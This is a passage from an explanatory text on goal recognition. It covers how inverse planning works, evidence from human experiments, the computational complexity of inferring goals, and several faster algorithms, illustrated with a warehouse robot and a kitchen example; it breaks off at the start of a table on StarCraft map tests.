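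Despite these advantages, inverse planning needs the value of every action in every state for every goal, and a record of the actor's behaviour without gaps, as Ramírez and Geffner note. These requirements are easy to meet on a small grid. In the block problems or a kitchen, where the number of possible states is enormous, comparing the costs of a few plans is much more practical.

### Do people infer goals this way?

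Even babies seem to expect others to act efficiently. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe experiments by the psychologists Gergely and Csibra in which infants repeatedly watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle still took the curved path than when it went straight, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants who had watched the same jump with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths.

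To get finer measurements, Baker and colleagues showed adults short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three goals marked A, B and C. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens. The maze had a wall, and in some versions the wall had a gap that the dot could pass through. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The experiment had 16 participants and 99 different displays.

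The researchers compared the ratings with four models that make different assumptions about goals. Their example is a woman walking down the street who suddenly turns and runs back the way she came. In the first model, the actor has a single fixed goal, so the woman may be pursuing hers erratically. In the second, the goal may change after any step, so she may have changed her mind about where to go. In the third, the actor may make a stop on the way to the goal, so she may have gone that way to post a letter and just posted it. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and assumes that the actor is heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

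In a second experiment, 16 participants saw the dot's path up to a late point and then judged which goal it had been pursuing at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched up to four complete paths to a single marked goal and predicted which of two paths the alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

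| Model | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did surprisingly well in the first experiment, because in most of the displays the dot headed for one goal and its latest move was nearly as informative as its whole path. The rule did worse when the latest move was ambiguous. In some displays, the dot had gone round the wall although the gap offered a shorter way to B, and was now moving in a direction that suited A and B equally. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, evidently because a dot bound for B would have used the gap. The models that took the whole path into account also favoured A, while the rule of thumb gave the two almost equal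 probability.

When the dot then turned clearly towards B, people immediately switched their guess to B. The model with a single fixed goal still rated A more likely, because it could treat the turn only as a mistake and gave the earlier moves as much weight as before. The changing-goal model switched as people did, and it worked best when goal changes were assumed to be possible but rare.

In the third experiment, people inferred a stop on the way mainly when the dot made a large detour that no obstacle explained, and they became more confident when it passed through the same spot from several starting points. This is sensible, because a man who passes the same shop whether he is walking home from work or from the dentist probably wants something there. A model of changing goals cannot use this evidence well, because it treats each detour as a new change of mind and predicts more of them.

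No single model or value of β was best in all three experiments. The best model in each experiment matched people's judgements most closely with a β of 2 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment expected more erratic behaviour partly because the instructions said that scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. People may adjust how rational they assume an actor is, and which kinds of goal they consider, to fit what they know about the situation, which a recogniser with one fixed β cannot do.

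The correlations are impressive, but they are based on judgements averaged over all participants, so they don't show how well the models describe any one person. The participants also knew that the dots had goals and, in the first two experiments, where the goals were. Above all, the experiments measured whether people and models agree, not whether either is right. The researchers designed the paths, so there was no real agent whose goal could be used to check the judgements. If people share a mistaken idea of how others behave, a model that matches their judgements will reproduce the mistake.

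### From one goal to lasting preferences

A goal such as "reach B" belongs to a single task. An actor also has preferences that carry over from one task to the next, and inferring these requires a different method. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, according to a reward function its designers specify, which sets how much each state or action is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision problem.

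The warehouse worker walks to the packing tables on some days and to the loading bay on others, and the robot can use goal recognition to work out where she is going today. Over several weeks, it might also notice that she goes round one patch of floor when the detour is 10 metres but walks across it when the detour would be 15. Crossing the patch is therefore about as bad for her as walking an extra 10 to 15 metres. This holds wherever she is going, so it would help the robot predict her route even to a place she has never visited. The robot could not have learned this from a single walk, because one detour might have been a mistake or an errand.

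Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning have the same logic, and Baker and colleagues use both names for what their observers do. In their mazes, the actor receives a penalty for every move until it reaches its goal. Each candidate goal is thus a very simple reward function, and choosing among goals A, B and C means choosing among three such functions. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has no short list of candidates and may have to find a separate reward for every state. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe argue that this approach is too unconstrained to describe how people think about one another. People attribute goals that refer to particular objects or other agents, sometimes with preferred routes or stops on the way, and only a few such goals are plausible in any one situation.

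Without a short list of candidate goals, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Any figure between 10 and 15 metres explains the worker's detours equally well. Doubling every value in the reward function also fits, because her best routes stay the same. Even a reward function that gives every state and action the same value fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs a further assumption to choose among these reward functions.

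For some purposes the choice hardly matters. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) had a program learn a task by watching an expert. They showed that it would perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it might never recover that function. A robot that only has to walk the worker's usual routes could learn them this way without knowing why she avoids that patch of floor. To plan a new layout for the warehouse, it would need to know whether she minds the place itself or the puddle on it.

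## Why is the computation so costly?

Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula compares two plans for each candidate goal, and an online recogniser has to find both plans again after every observation. Suppose a recogniser has 20 candidate goals, sees 50 actions one at a time, and needs 2 seconds to find each plan. It then makes

20 × 2 × 50 = 2,000

planner calls, which take 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. A single observation takes 80 seconds to process. If the actor takes one action every 5 seconds, it will have finished all 50 by the time the recogniser has dealt with three.

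The number of planner calls is easy to predict, because it grows in proportion to the number of goals and the number of observations. The calls don't depend on one another, so 40 computers could share them and process each observation in 2 seconds. The method of Pereira and colleagues, for actions with uncertain outcomes, makes one planner call per goal instead of two, but they say these calls still take the most computation. It is much harder to predict how long one call will take, or how long the list of goals will get if the actor can pursue several at once.

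### How hard one planner call can be

A planner searches among states, and every fact that can be true or false doubles the number of states. Ten facts give 1,024 states, and 50 facts give more than 10¹⁵. On many problems, good planners look at only a tiny fraction of the states, but no known planner does so on all problems. The plan can also be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take 7 moves, and 20 discs take 1,048,575.

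Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, *n*. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as n², and a problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time. The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all the others. Classical planning, the kind described so far, in which each action has only one possible outcome, is PSPACE-complete, as Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues (2012) recall in *Parameterized Complexity and Kernel Bounds for Hard Planning Problems*. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly illustrates why memory is not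 the obstacle, since the player only has to remember where the discs are now but may have to make a million moves.

The class NP, which lies inside PSPACE, contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method solves any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

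Planning becomes hard even with very simple actions. Bäckström and colleagues list how hard it is to decide whether a plan of at most a given length exists. If actions have no preconditions and only one effect each, this takes polynomial time. With two effects, the problem is already NP-hard, because an action may make one wanted fact true and another false, and restoring the second may make others false. With two preconditions and two effects, it is PSPACE-complete. Grinding beans, as modelled earlier, has one precondition and two effects, so these results don't guarantee a fast answer even for Alice's kitchen.

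### Several goals at once

Inferring the goal could still be hard even if the recogniser were given all the likelihoods and never had to run a planner. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple, and happily eat a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. The three models that Baker and colleagues tested cannot represent this directly, because they allow only one goal at a time, apart from stops on the way to it. Blokpoel proved that those models are tractable, but that the problem becomes NP-hard when the actor can have any number of goals at once.

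The proof uses 3SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition has the form "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy all of them. Blokpoel turns each variable into a goal that the actor either has or lacks, and each condition into an action that the actor takes only if the condition holds. The recogniser sees all the actions and has to solve the puzzle to find a combination of goals that explains them. A fast method for inferring goals would therefore also be a fast method for 3SAT.

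Similarly, when Alice opens the fridge at breakfast, she wants juice, milk or cream cheese, or more than one of them. Each action rules out a few combinations, but no single action shows exactly what she wants. Ten goals that she may or may not have make 1,024 combinations. A recogniser that treated each combination as a candidate goal would make 2,048 planner calls per observation, which would take more than an hour at 2 seconds per call. Thirty such goals make over a billion combinations.

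*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares polynomial and exponential growth using a computer that performs 100,000 steps a second. For an input of size 50, a method that takes n² steps needs 25 milliseconds, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 357 years. A computer a million times faster would cut the 357 years to about three hours, but with 20 more items in the input it would again need about 357 years.

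### What has to be small

An NP-hard problem may still be manageable if only some part of the input makes it hard. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity *k* if some method solves it in time

f(k) · nᶜ,

where *c* is a constant and f(k) may grow as fast as it likes. Suppose the time is 2ᵏ · n steps. With k = 3 and an input of size one million, that is 8 million steps, which is nothing for a computer. With k = 60 and an input of size 100, it is more than 10²⁰. The size of the input hardly matters here, provided *k* is small.

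Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for such quantities in Bayesian goal inference. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results in terms of five:

- the number of actions the recogniser observes
- the number of different actions available to the actor at each step
- the number of goals the actor may have at once
- the number of values each goal can take (the son's hunger might be little, medium or big, which makes three)
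- the ambiguity, 1 − p, where *p* is the probability of the most probable combination of goals.

Inference is tractable if the number of values per goal is small and either the number of goals or the ambiguity is also small. In the kitchen, the mother considers two goals, one with three values and one with two, so she has only six combinations to compare. If the best of them has a probability of 0.6, the ambiguity is 0.4.

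Other restrictions that sound helpful are not enough. Even with few observed actions and few available actions, the problem remains intractable if there are few goals but many values per goal, or many goals but few values per goal. Watching the actor for longer doesn't guarantee an easy inference. Neither does watching it only briefly, since Blokpoel showed how to encode an entire 3SAT puzzle in a single observed action. No one has proved whether low ambiguity alone is enough, but Zeppi and Blokpoel assume it isn't.

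### Why approximation is not a general cure

Settling for an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty in general. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) shows that, for the general problem of finding the most probable explanation, it is also NP-hard to find one whose probability is close to the highest, or even one whose probability is above a fixed threshold, however low. The paper responds to cognitive scientists, who often appeal to approximation when critics object that Bayesian models of the mind are intractable. The 3SAT construction helps explain the result, because a combination of goals that fails to explain even one of the actions has a probability of zero, even if it explains all the others.

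"Approximate" can also mean several things. Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish an answer that is almost as probable as the best one, an answer that resembles the best one, and an answer that is probably the best one but may occasionally be wrong. An answer can be approximate in one of these senses but not another. For example, an answer that gets nine of the actor's ten goals right resembles the truth, but it may be very improbable if the tenth goal conflicts with something the actor did.

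Sampling is the usual way to get an answer that is probably right. The recogniser randomly fills in the facts it cannot see and works out which goals best explain the actions. It repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. If there are two possible answers, the recogniser needs about 100 samples for a reliable majority when the better one comes up 60% of the time, but tens of millions when it comes up 50.01% of the time. With 30 unseen yes-or-no facts, the better answer's lead can be as small as one case in a billion.

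Kwisthout and van Rooij show that sampling does work when the variables take few values, the connections between them are mostly local, and the unseen facts rarely change which explanation is best. Finding the exact answer remains intractable even under these conditions, so the approximation does help. They argue that human beliefs probably meet the conditions, but know of no experiment confirming the one about unseen facts.

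### Why people seem to manage

People usually seem to understand what someone nearby is doing within a second or so, even while thinking about other things, yet the models of how they do this are intractable. Kwisthout and van Rooij call this the tractability paradox. One response is to give up the models. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whom Blokpoel quotes, argues that a model of thinking has to be tractable in the real world, which excludes NP-hard models, and that people rely on simple rules instead. Baker and colleagues' first maze experiment gives this view some support, because the latest-move rule did well in it, but the rule failed on the ambiguous moves.

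Blokpoel keeps the Bayesian model and proposes that everyday cases are restricted ones. People rarely pursue many goals at once, partly because planning for them would be hard too, and their actions often point clearly to one combination of goals. This predicts that observers will cope with many goals if the actions are unambiguous, and with ambiguous actions if the goals are few, but will become slow or inaccurate when there are many goals and the actions are also ambiguous. Blokpoel suggested this test but did not run it. It is a good test because a general appeal to human cleverness, or to approximation, would not predict this pattern.

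The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki looks for the explanation outside the observer's mind. According to the mindshaping hypothesis, imitation, teaching and social norms make people behave alike, which makes their behavior easier to interpret. Zeppi and Blokpoel checked this claim by asking which of the five quantities each kind of convention could keep small.

| Effect of shared conventions | Quantity it keeps small |
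|---|---|
| Rituals shorten what people do | Observed actions |
| People pass on only some behaviours | Available actions |
| Habit and culture limit what people attempt at once | Simultaneous goals |
| Teaching and norms tie each behaviour more closely to a purpose | Ambiguity |
| None known | Values per goal |

The conventions in the first three rows are not enough, even together. Those in the third or fourth row would be enough if each goal also had few possible values. Every known tractable case needs that restriction, and no known convention provides it. People share most of their goals, but the shared set may still be enormous. So mindshaping explains at most part of why people recognize goals so quickly. Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that there may be a convention nobody has identified yet, or a mental process that picks out the few relevant goals. How such a process could work is a notoriously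 hard problem.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a process of roughly this kind. In its model, an observer uses cues in the scene to propose a few likely goals, then tests only those by inverse planning. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and tried to guess the word. The model predicted their guesses better than quick guessing from cues or exact inference over hundreds of words. It was about as accurate as exact inference but needed a fraction of the computation. Misleading cues led both the participants and the model to wrong guesses at first. This is probably the best available account of how people avoid considering a long list of candidates. It doesn't resolve the whole paradox, because the person stacking the blocks spelled one word at a time, and the NP-hardness comes from several goals at once.

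Engineers usually avoid the problem by writing a short list of candidate goals themselves. This list supplies the restriction missing from the mindshaping account, but the actor may want something that isn't on it.

### When the actor also models the recogniser

Actors sometimes also choose actions for their effect on the observer. If Alice holds her mug up to the camera, she must work out how the robot will interpret the gesture. *Intentional communication* (van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2011) analysed this situation with a sender and a receiver. The sender has practical goals, such as making coffee, and communicative goals, such as telling the robot to grind the beans. The receiver has to infer only the communicative goals.

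The receiver's task is NP-hard in general. It becomes tractable if the sender has few practical goals and either has few things to communicate or signals fairly unambiguously. A clear signal alone is not enough, because the receiver has to consider every combination of practical goals that might also have influenced the sender's actions. If Alice only gestures and isn't also making breakfast, a clear gesture is enough.

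The sender's task is harder. Even if it has few goals of both kinds, choosing the actions remains intractable unless the sequence of actions is also short. For the tractable case, van Rooij and colleagues describe a method that goes through the possible sequences and simulates the receiver's reading of each one. With five possible actions at each step, there are 125 sequences of three steps and about 95 trillion of 20 steps. If each simulated reading took 80 seconds, as in the example with 20 goals, even the 125 short sequences would take nearly three hours. To model Alice as a sender, a robot would have to reproduce her search. Van Rooij and colleagues' model includes a sender who simulates a receiver, but not a receiver who simulates the sender in return. With every further level of "she thinks that I think", each simulated reading would need its own search, and the computing time could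 multiply again.

Keeping track of beliefs can take a lot of computation even when the observer doesn't have to infer goals. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) analyses a model in which an observer watches a series of events and must decide whether a statement about people's beliefs is then true, such as "Alice thinks the robot knows where the mug is". The observer keeps a set of possible worlds and updates it after each event. If the robot moves something and cannot tell whether Alice noticed, each world may split into one where she did and one where she didn't. After 20 such events, there can be more than a million worlds for each one at the start. Van de Pol and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. When they restricted features such as the number of agents, most combinations of restrictions left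 the problem intractable, but one made it tractable.

### What the proofs imply for a real system

Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. But a proof that a problem is NP-hard does not show how common the slow cases are. A planner can easily find routes on a warehouse map with 10,000 squares, because it can examine every square in a fraction of a second. Real behaviour is also rarely as all-or-nothing as the actions in the 3SAT construction.

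As van Rooij and colleagues stress, the proofs apply to every possible algorithm, so a cleverer program for the same general problem will not get round them. Changing to another kind of model may not help either. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, point out that learning another agent's behaviour as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, is NP-complete even if an approximate model will do. They add that the number of possible explanations often grows exponentially when a recogniser infers plans from complex hierarchies of actions.

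Good performance on small tests is therefore weak evidence of good performance on larger problems. A recogniser that handles an actor with three simultaneous goals may be useless with fifteen, so its designer needs some reason to expect that the critical quantities will stay small in use. The designer may have no such reason when the actor is an opponent, because an opponent can make its actions ambiguous on purpose.

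A tractable computation can still be too slow. The warehouse robot considers only two destinations, which requires four planner calls. At 2 seconds each, the calls take 8 seconds, but the robot has only 1.5. Unless it runs them in parallel, each call must take at most 0.375 seconds, and a designer can check this only by timing the planner on the real map.

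## How can planning-based recognition be made fast enough?

The warehouse robot is short of time because it starts planning only when the worker turns, but it could do some of the planning earlier. The shortest route from the start of the aisle to each destination doesn't depend on what she does, so the robot can find it before she arrives. Once she turns, the robot only needs to find the shortest route from her current position to each destination and add it to the path she has already walked. This reduces the planner calls from four to two, but at 2 seconds each they still take 4 seconds, and the robot has 1.5.

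In *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, Vered and Kaminka (2017) start from this version. For 20 goals and 50 observations, it needs 20 planner calls in advance and 1,000 while the actor moves, compared with 2,000 for the 2010 formula. They score each goal by dividing the cost of the cheapest plan from the start by the total cost of the path so far and the cheapest continuation. On the open grid, after two steps east and one north, the ratios are 4/6 for A, 8/8 for B and 4/8 for C. Scaled to add up to 1, they give B 0.46, a much weaker lead than under the exponential formulas, but the ranking is the same.

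### Replanning only when something changes

If the worker walks another metre along the route the robot expected, planning again will reveal nothing new. Vered and Kaminka's recogniser therefore checks which goal's current plan passes closest to the actor's new position. If that goal is already ranked most likely, the recogniser keeps all its plans and removes the part the actor has completed. Otherwise it plans again for every goal. It can also permanently drop a goal when the actor's latest move and the plan for that goal point in directions more than 120° apart.

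They tested both rules on 220 routes through a three-dimensional maze of cubicles, with ten possible destinations.

| Version | Planner calls | Planning time (seconds) | True goal ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans again after every observation | 265 | 105 | 20.2% |
| Plans again only when needed | 149 | 50 | 33.9% |
| Drops unlikely goals | 151 | 75 | 40.5% |
| Does both | 91 | 36 | 40.2% |
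| Never plans again | 9 | 7 | 9.5% |

Surprisingly, the recogniser was more accurate when it planned less, unless it stopped planning altogether. Vered and Kaminka explain that dropping a goal also removes any noise its plans add to the ranking. Replanning less often may help for a similar reason, since their planner searched randomly for up to a second and could return a slightly different path each time.

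The average time is misleading, though, because the method saves planner calls on the least informative observations. An observation that overturns the ranking, as the decisive one often will, still triggers a call for every remaining goal. At about 0.4 seconds per call, ten goals take 4 seconds. The method doesn't help the warehouse robot, because the worker's turn is the kind of observation that makes it plan again.

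Dropping goals is also risky. If the worker steps back to let a trolley pass, the robot may drop her true destination, and no later observation can restore it. Dropping goals saves less time when the goals are close together, because few of them ever look clearly wrong. With 19 clustered destinations, the two rules together cut planning time by half instead of two thirds, and the true goal ranked first in 26% of cases instead of 40%.

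Even the slow version, which replans after every observation, can be useful if the observed agent is slow enough. In a simulated football match, one robot had to take up a position that depended on where its team-mate was going. Averaged over twelve combinations of starting point and destination, this took 8.8 seconds when the robot knew the destination beforehand, 22.6 seconds when it waited for the team-mate to arrive, and 15.7 seconds when it used recognition.

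### Counting landmarks

Landmarks, which the counterplanner used to block an opponent, can also help recognise an actor's goal. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) score each goal by the share of its landmarks that the actor has already achieved. They compute the landmarks once per problem. At run time, the recogniser only counts the landmarks achieved for each goal and divides by that goal's total, without calling a planner.

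Their example uses lettered blocks and the words RED, BED and SAD, each spelled from top to bottom in a tower. Suppose the tower must stand on the table, and at the start D is on B, E is on A, and R and S are free. To build RED, the actor has to hold D, put it on the table, hold E, put it on D, hold R and put it on E, which makes six landmarks. BED also has six, with B in place of R. SAD has seven, because the actor must lift E out of the way before it can pick up A. (This leaves out facts such as "nothing is on top of A".)

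| The actor has just | RED | BED | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| put D on the table | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/7 |
| lifted E off A | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/7 |
| put E on D | 4/6 | 4/6 | 3/7 |
| picked up R | 5/6 | 4/6 | 3/7 |

RED scores highest, but the table also shows two flaws in the method. First, SAD scores lower from the first row only because it has more landmarks, although moving D is just as necessary for SAD as for the others. Second, a landmark score can never fall, so SAD stays at 3/7 when the actor puts E on D, even though an actor building SAD would now have to take E off again. A method based on cost would count those two wasted actions against SAD.

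A second version of the score gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. If each landmark counts as 1 divided by the number of goals that need it, holding R counts three times as much as holding D. After the last row, RED scores 0.71 and BED 0.43, a wider gap than the first version's 0.83 and 0.67. Pereira and colleagues also use landmarks as a filter, which rules out goals with clearly lower scores and leaves the rest to a slower method.

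Finding every landmark can take a lot of computation, so in practice programs look for a subset they can find quickly. The number of landmarks depends on how much choice the actor has. In a kitchen, nobody can make filter coffee without ground beans. On an open grid, an actor can go round any square, so the only unavoidable squares are the start and the destination, and the score for A, B or C hardly changes until the actor gets there.

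### Estimating the cost without finding the plan

To compare goals, the recogniser needs only the cost of a plan, and it can estimate this without settling the order of the actions. The tool is a linear program, which finds the values of a set of variables that minimise a weighted sum while meeting conditions that are also weighted sums. Unlike planning in general, it takes polynomial time. Here the variable Yₐ stands for the number of times the plan uses action *a*, and the program minimises

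Σ cost(a) · Yₐ

under conditions that every real plan for the goal satisfies. Landmarks supply some of them. If Alice can grind her beans only with the grinder or the mortar, then Y(grinder) + Y(mortar) ≥ 1. Others work like bookkeeping: she can't take the mug out of the cupboard twice unless somebody puts it back in between. Since every real plan satisfies all the conditions, the minimum cannot be higher than the cost of the cheapest real plan.

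*An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues, 2020) adds the observations as further conditions. If the recogniser has seen an action *k* times, then Yₐ ≥ k. Solving the program for each goal with and without these conditions gives two estimates, and a small difference between them is evidence for the goal. This is extra-cost scoring with estimates in place of costs. The recogniser can solve the program without observations in advance, but it has to solve the version with observations again after each new one.

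The method ignores the order of the actions. Suppose the recogniser on the grid has seen only one step, from (0,3) north to (0,4). An actor going to A at (4,0) would have to walk up there and back down, which takes 12 steps. But a program whose conditions only balance how often the actor enters and leaves each square can reach a total of 6, by adding the observed step and one step back to the direct route of 4 steps. The two added steps form a separate loop that the actor could never have reached from that route. The program therefore estimates 2 extra steps for A instead of 8. C still ranks first, with 0 extra steps, but by a smaller margin than it should.

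Adding more conditions makes the estimate tighter. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) proves that the estimate with observations never exceeds the true cost of a plan that fits them. It also adds landmark conditions drawn from the observations. These raised the estimates more for goals that fit the observations badly than for goals that fit well, which helps a recogniser tell them apart.

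The 2020 paper also guarantees that if the recogniser sees every action of a completed plan, and each action has a cost of 1, the true goal will be among those with the lowest estimate, even if the actor took a roundabout way. This is because, for a plan of *n* actions, no goal's estimate can be below *n*, and the true goal's estimate is exactly *n*. Other goals may tie with it. When some actions are missing from the observations, the recogniser keeps more goals. For example, if the lowest estimate is 10 and it has seen 4 actions, it counts 6 as missing and keeps every goal with an estimate of up to 16. A false observation is worse than a missing one, because it forces the plan to include an action the actor never took and may leave the program without a solution.

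### Simulating actors who plan as they go

All these methods compare the actor's behaviour with an optimal plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the actor, like the recogniser, has limited time to plan. The main aim was to recognise the goals of actors who make mistakes, but the assumption also saves computation, because the recogniser doesn't have to work out a whole plan if the actor hasn't done so yet.

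Sequential inverse plan search runs several simulated actors for each possible goal, ten in the main tests. Each one draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it may examine, and searches towards its goal until the budget runs out. The search favours states that seem to lie on short routes to the goal, but chooses partly at random. The simulated actor then follows a partial plan to a promising state it has found, and plans again only when it gets there or ends up somewhere unexpected. After each observation, the recogniser gives more weight to the simulated actors that behaved like the real one. A goal's probability is its share of the total weight. When a few simulated actors hold most of the weight, the recogniser can replace the others with copies of them. This can eliminate some goals, so an optional step brings goals back by proposing ones near the actor's current position.

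At any moment only a few simulated actors have reached the end of their plans, so only those need more planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this approach with a form of inverse planning that computes in advance what an actor with each goal would do in every state. The times are in seconds.

| Domain | Goals | Plan search: start-up | Plan search: each step | All states: start-up | All states: each step |
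|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on a small grid | 3 | 13 | 1.8 | 2 | under 0.01 |
| Maze with keys and gems | 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 3,326 | 0.1 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 21 | 2.5 | 687 | 0.3 |
| Attacks on computers | 20 | 375 | 6.6 | 18,038 | 0.8 |

Working everything out in advance is easily the better choice for the taxi problem, which has 125 states, but it fails on the attack problems, which have about 10³⁰. When the researchers stopped it after 250,000 steps, it picked the true goal 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 goals. Plan search picked the true goal 87% of the time when given three quarters of the actions.

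The method needs computing time at each step, and of these four domains, only in the maze would it be fast enough for the warehouse robot's 1.5-second limit. Ten simulated actors are also a small sample. If none of the ten with the true goal happens to plan as the real actor did, that goal will wrongly look unlikely.

### Ranking only a few goals

With over a thousand goals, even one planner call per goal is too many. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen where 5 starters, 30 main courses and 5 desserts combine into more than 1,000 possible meals. Its hierarchical model of the kitchen breaks a task such as making soup into smaller ones, down to single actions such as chopping an onion. A planner may also run out of time on some meals. A timeout doesn't show that a meal is impossible, so the recogniser would have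 no sound way to rank it.

One solution is to let the planner choose the goals. The recogniser has the planner find a low-cost plan that includes the observations and ends in any of the meals. It then removes the meal that plan produces from the options and repeats the search until it has five meals. For each of the five, it also finds a plan without the observations and compares each pair of plans, as in the 2010 formula. This takes at most ten planner calls and no advance computation. Problems took 23.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.1 seconds for an earlier method that returns a single meal with no probability.

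Meals outside the five get no probability at all, and early on the true one is usually among them.

| Share of actions seen | True meal among the five | True meal ranked first | Earlier method correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 72.9% | 44.0% | 32.6% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| 80% | 100% | 80.3% | 91.5% |

After a fifth of the actions, the probabilities of the five selected meals add up to 1, but in nearly four cases out of five the cook is making something else. The selection probably favours simple meals, because a single main course takes fewer actions than three courses that begin the same way. A robot that used these numbers would have to treat them as a ranking of five suggestions.

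The earlier method does better later on because it always picks the meal with the lowest plan cost among those that fit, and the simulated cooks followed lowest-cost plans. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and when they scored the five meals by plan cost alone, their method did about as well as the earlier one at that stage. On a second set of problems, about emergency response, their method's top three guesses included the true goal in 90% of cases after a fifth of the actions, while the earlier method was right in 65%. But they left out the problems that took the earlier method more than 500 seconds, where a shortcut matters most.

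### Storing paths in advance

A recogniser that knows where the actor will start can finish all its planning before the actor moves. In *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (Tesch, Amado and Meneguzzi, 2023), the recogniser stores one or more paths to each goal, with the position the actor should have reached at each moment. At run time it only measures distances. If *d* is the average distance between the actor's observed positions and a stored path at the same moments, the path's score is

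1 − exp(−1/d).

Suppose the worker has stayed an average of 0.5 metres from the stored path to the packing tables and 2 metres from the stored path that turns right. These distances give scores of 0.86 and 0.39, which scale to probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. The number of planner calls no longer depends on how many observations arrive.

A single stored path per goal is not enough when there are several good routes. One test map had a large round obstacle in the middle, so many journeys were equally short on either side. With one stored path per goal, 66% of the goals the recogniser named were right, compared with 77% when it planned again after every observation and 85% when it stored 15 paths per goal. Over all the maps, one path per goal did about as well as repeated planning, and most of the improvement from storing more paths came with the first five.

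Distances measured at matching moments also depend on the worker's speed. If she stops to tie her shoe, the expected position on each stored path keeps advancing, so her measured distance from every path grows.

Tesch, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping*, compare the shapes of paths instead. A path signature is a list of numbers of fixed length, however long the path. For movement in two dimensions, they use seven numbers. One is always 1. Two give the total distance moved east and north. The other four record how movements in the two directions combine, and this is where the order comes in. One of them adds up, over every bit of movement north, how far east the actor had already gone. For two steps east and then one north, it is 2 × 1 = 2. For one step north and then two east, it is 0, because the actor hadn't gone east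 at all when it moved north. The two paths end on the same square but have different signatures:

- east, east, north: 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0.5
- north, east, east: 1, 2, 1, 2, 0, 2, 0.5

These numbers don't depend on how fast the actor moved. Some mistakes also have no lasting effect on them. If the actor steps north and then straight back south, the numbers return to their previous values.

The recogniser computes in advance the signature of every stored path at each step and arranges the results in a tree, so that paths that begin alike share a branch. At run time, it computes the signature of the actor's path so far and compares it with the corresponding point on each branch. Each goal receives the score of its best branch, because averaging would penalise a goal for having other routes that the actor didn't take. The faster version matches points by time step, so a pause can still misalign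 the paths. A slower version uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to align it as closely as possible with the other.

### The comparison on StarCraft maps

The tests used 18 maps from the computer game StarCraft, scaled to 10 by 10 metres. A simulated two-wheeled robot drove between eight points on each map, so every problem had seven candidate goals. The recogniser received six observations per journey. Planning for each goal once in advance and again after each observation therefore takes 7 × (1 + 6) = 49 calls to the planner. Precision is the share of the goals the recogniser named that were correct.

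| Method | Planner calls | Preparation (seconds) | Online (seconds) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
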